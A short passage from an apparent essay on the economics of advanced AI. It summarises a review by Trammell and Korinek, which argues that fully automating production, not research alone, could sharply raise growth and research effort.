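This changes if machines can also replace people in production. In a review of the economics of AI that can do nearly all work, Trammell and Korinek find that automating research alone might not transform growth, but that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines without more workers. If output then grew 20% a year, spending a constant share of it on research would let research effort grow at least 20% a year too, even if chips and algorithms stopped improving.
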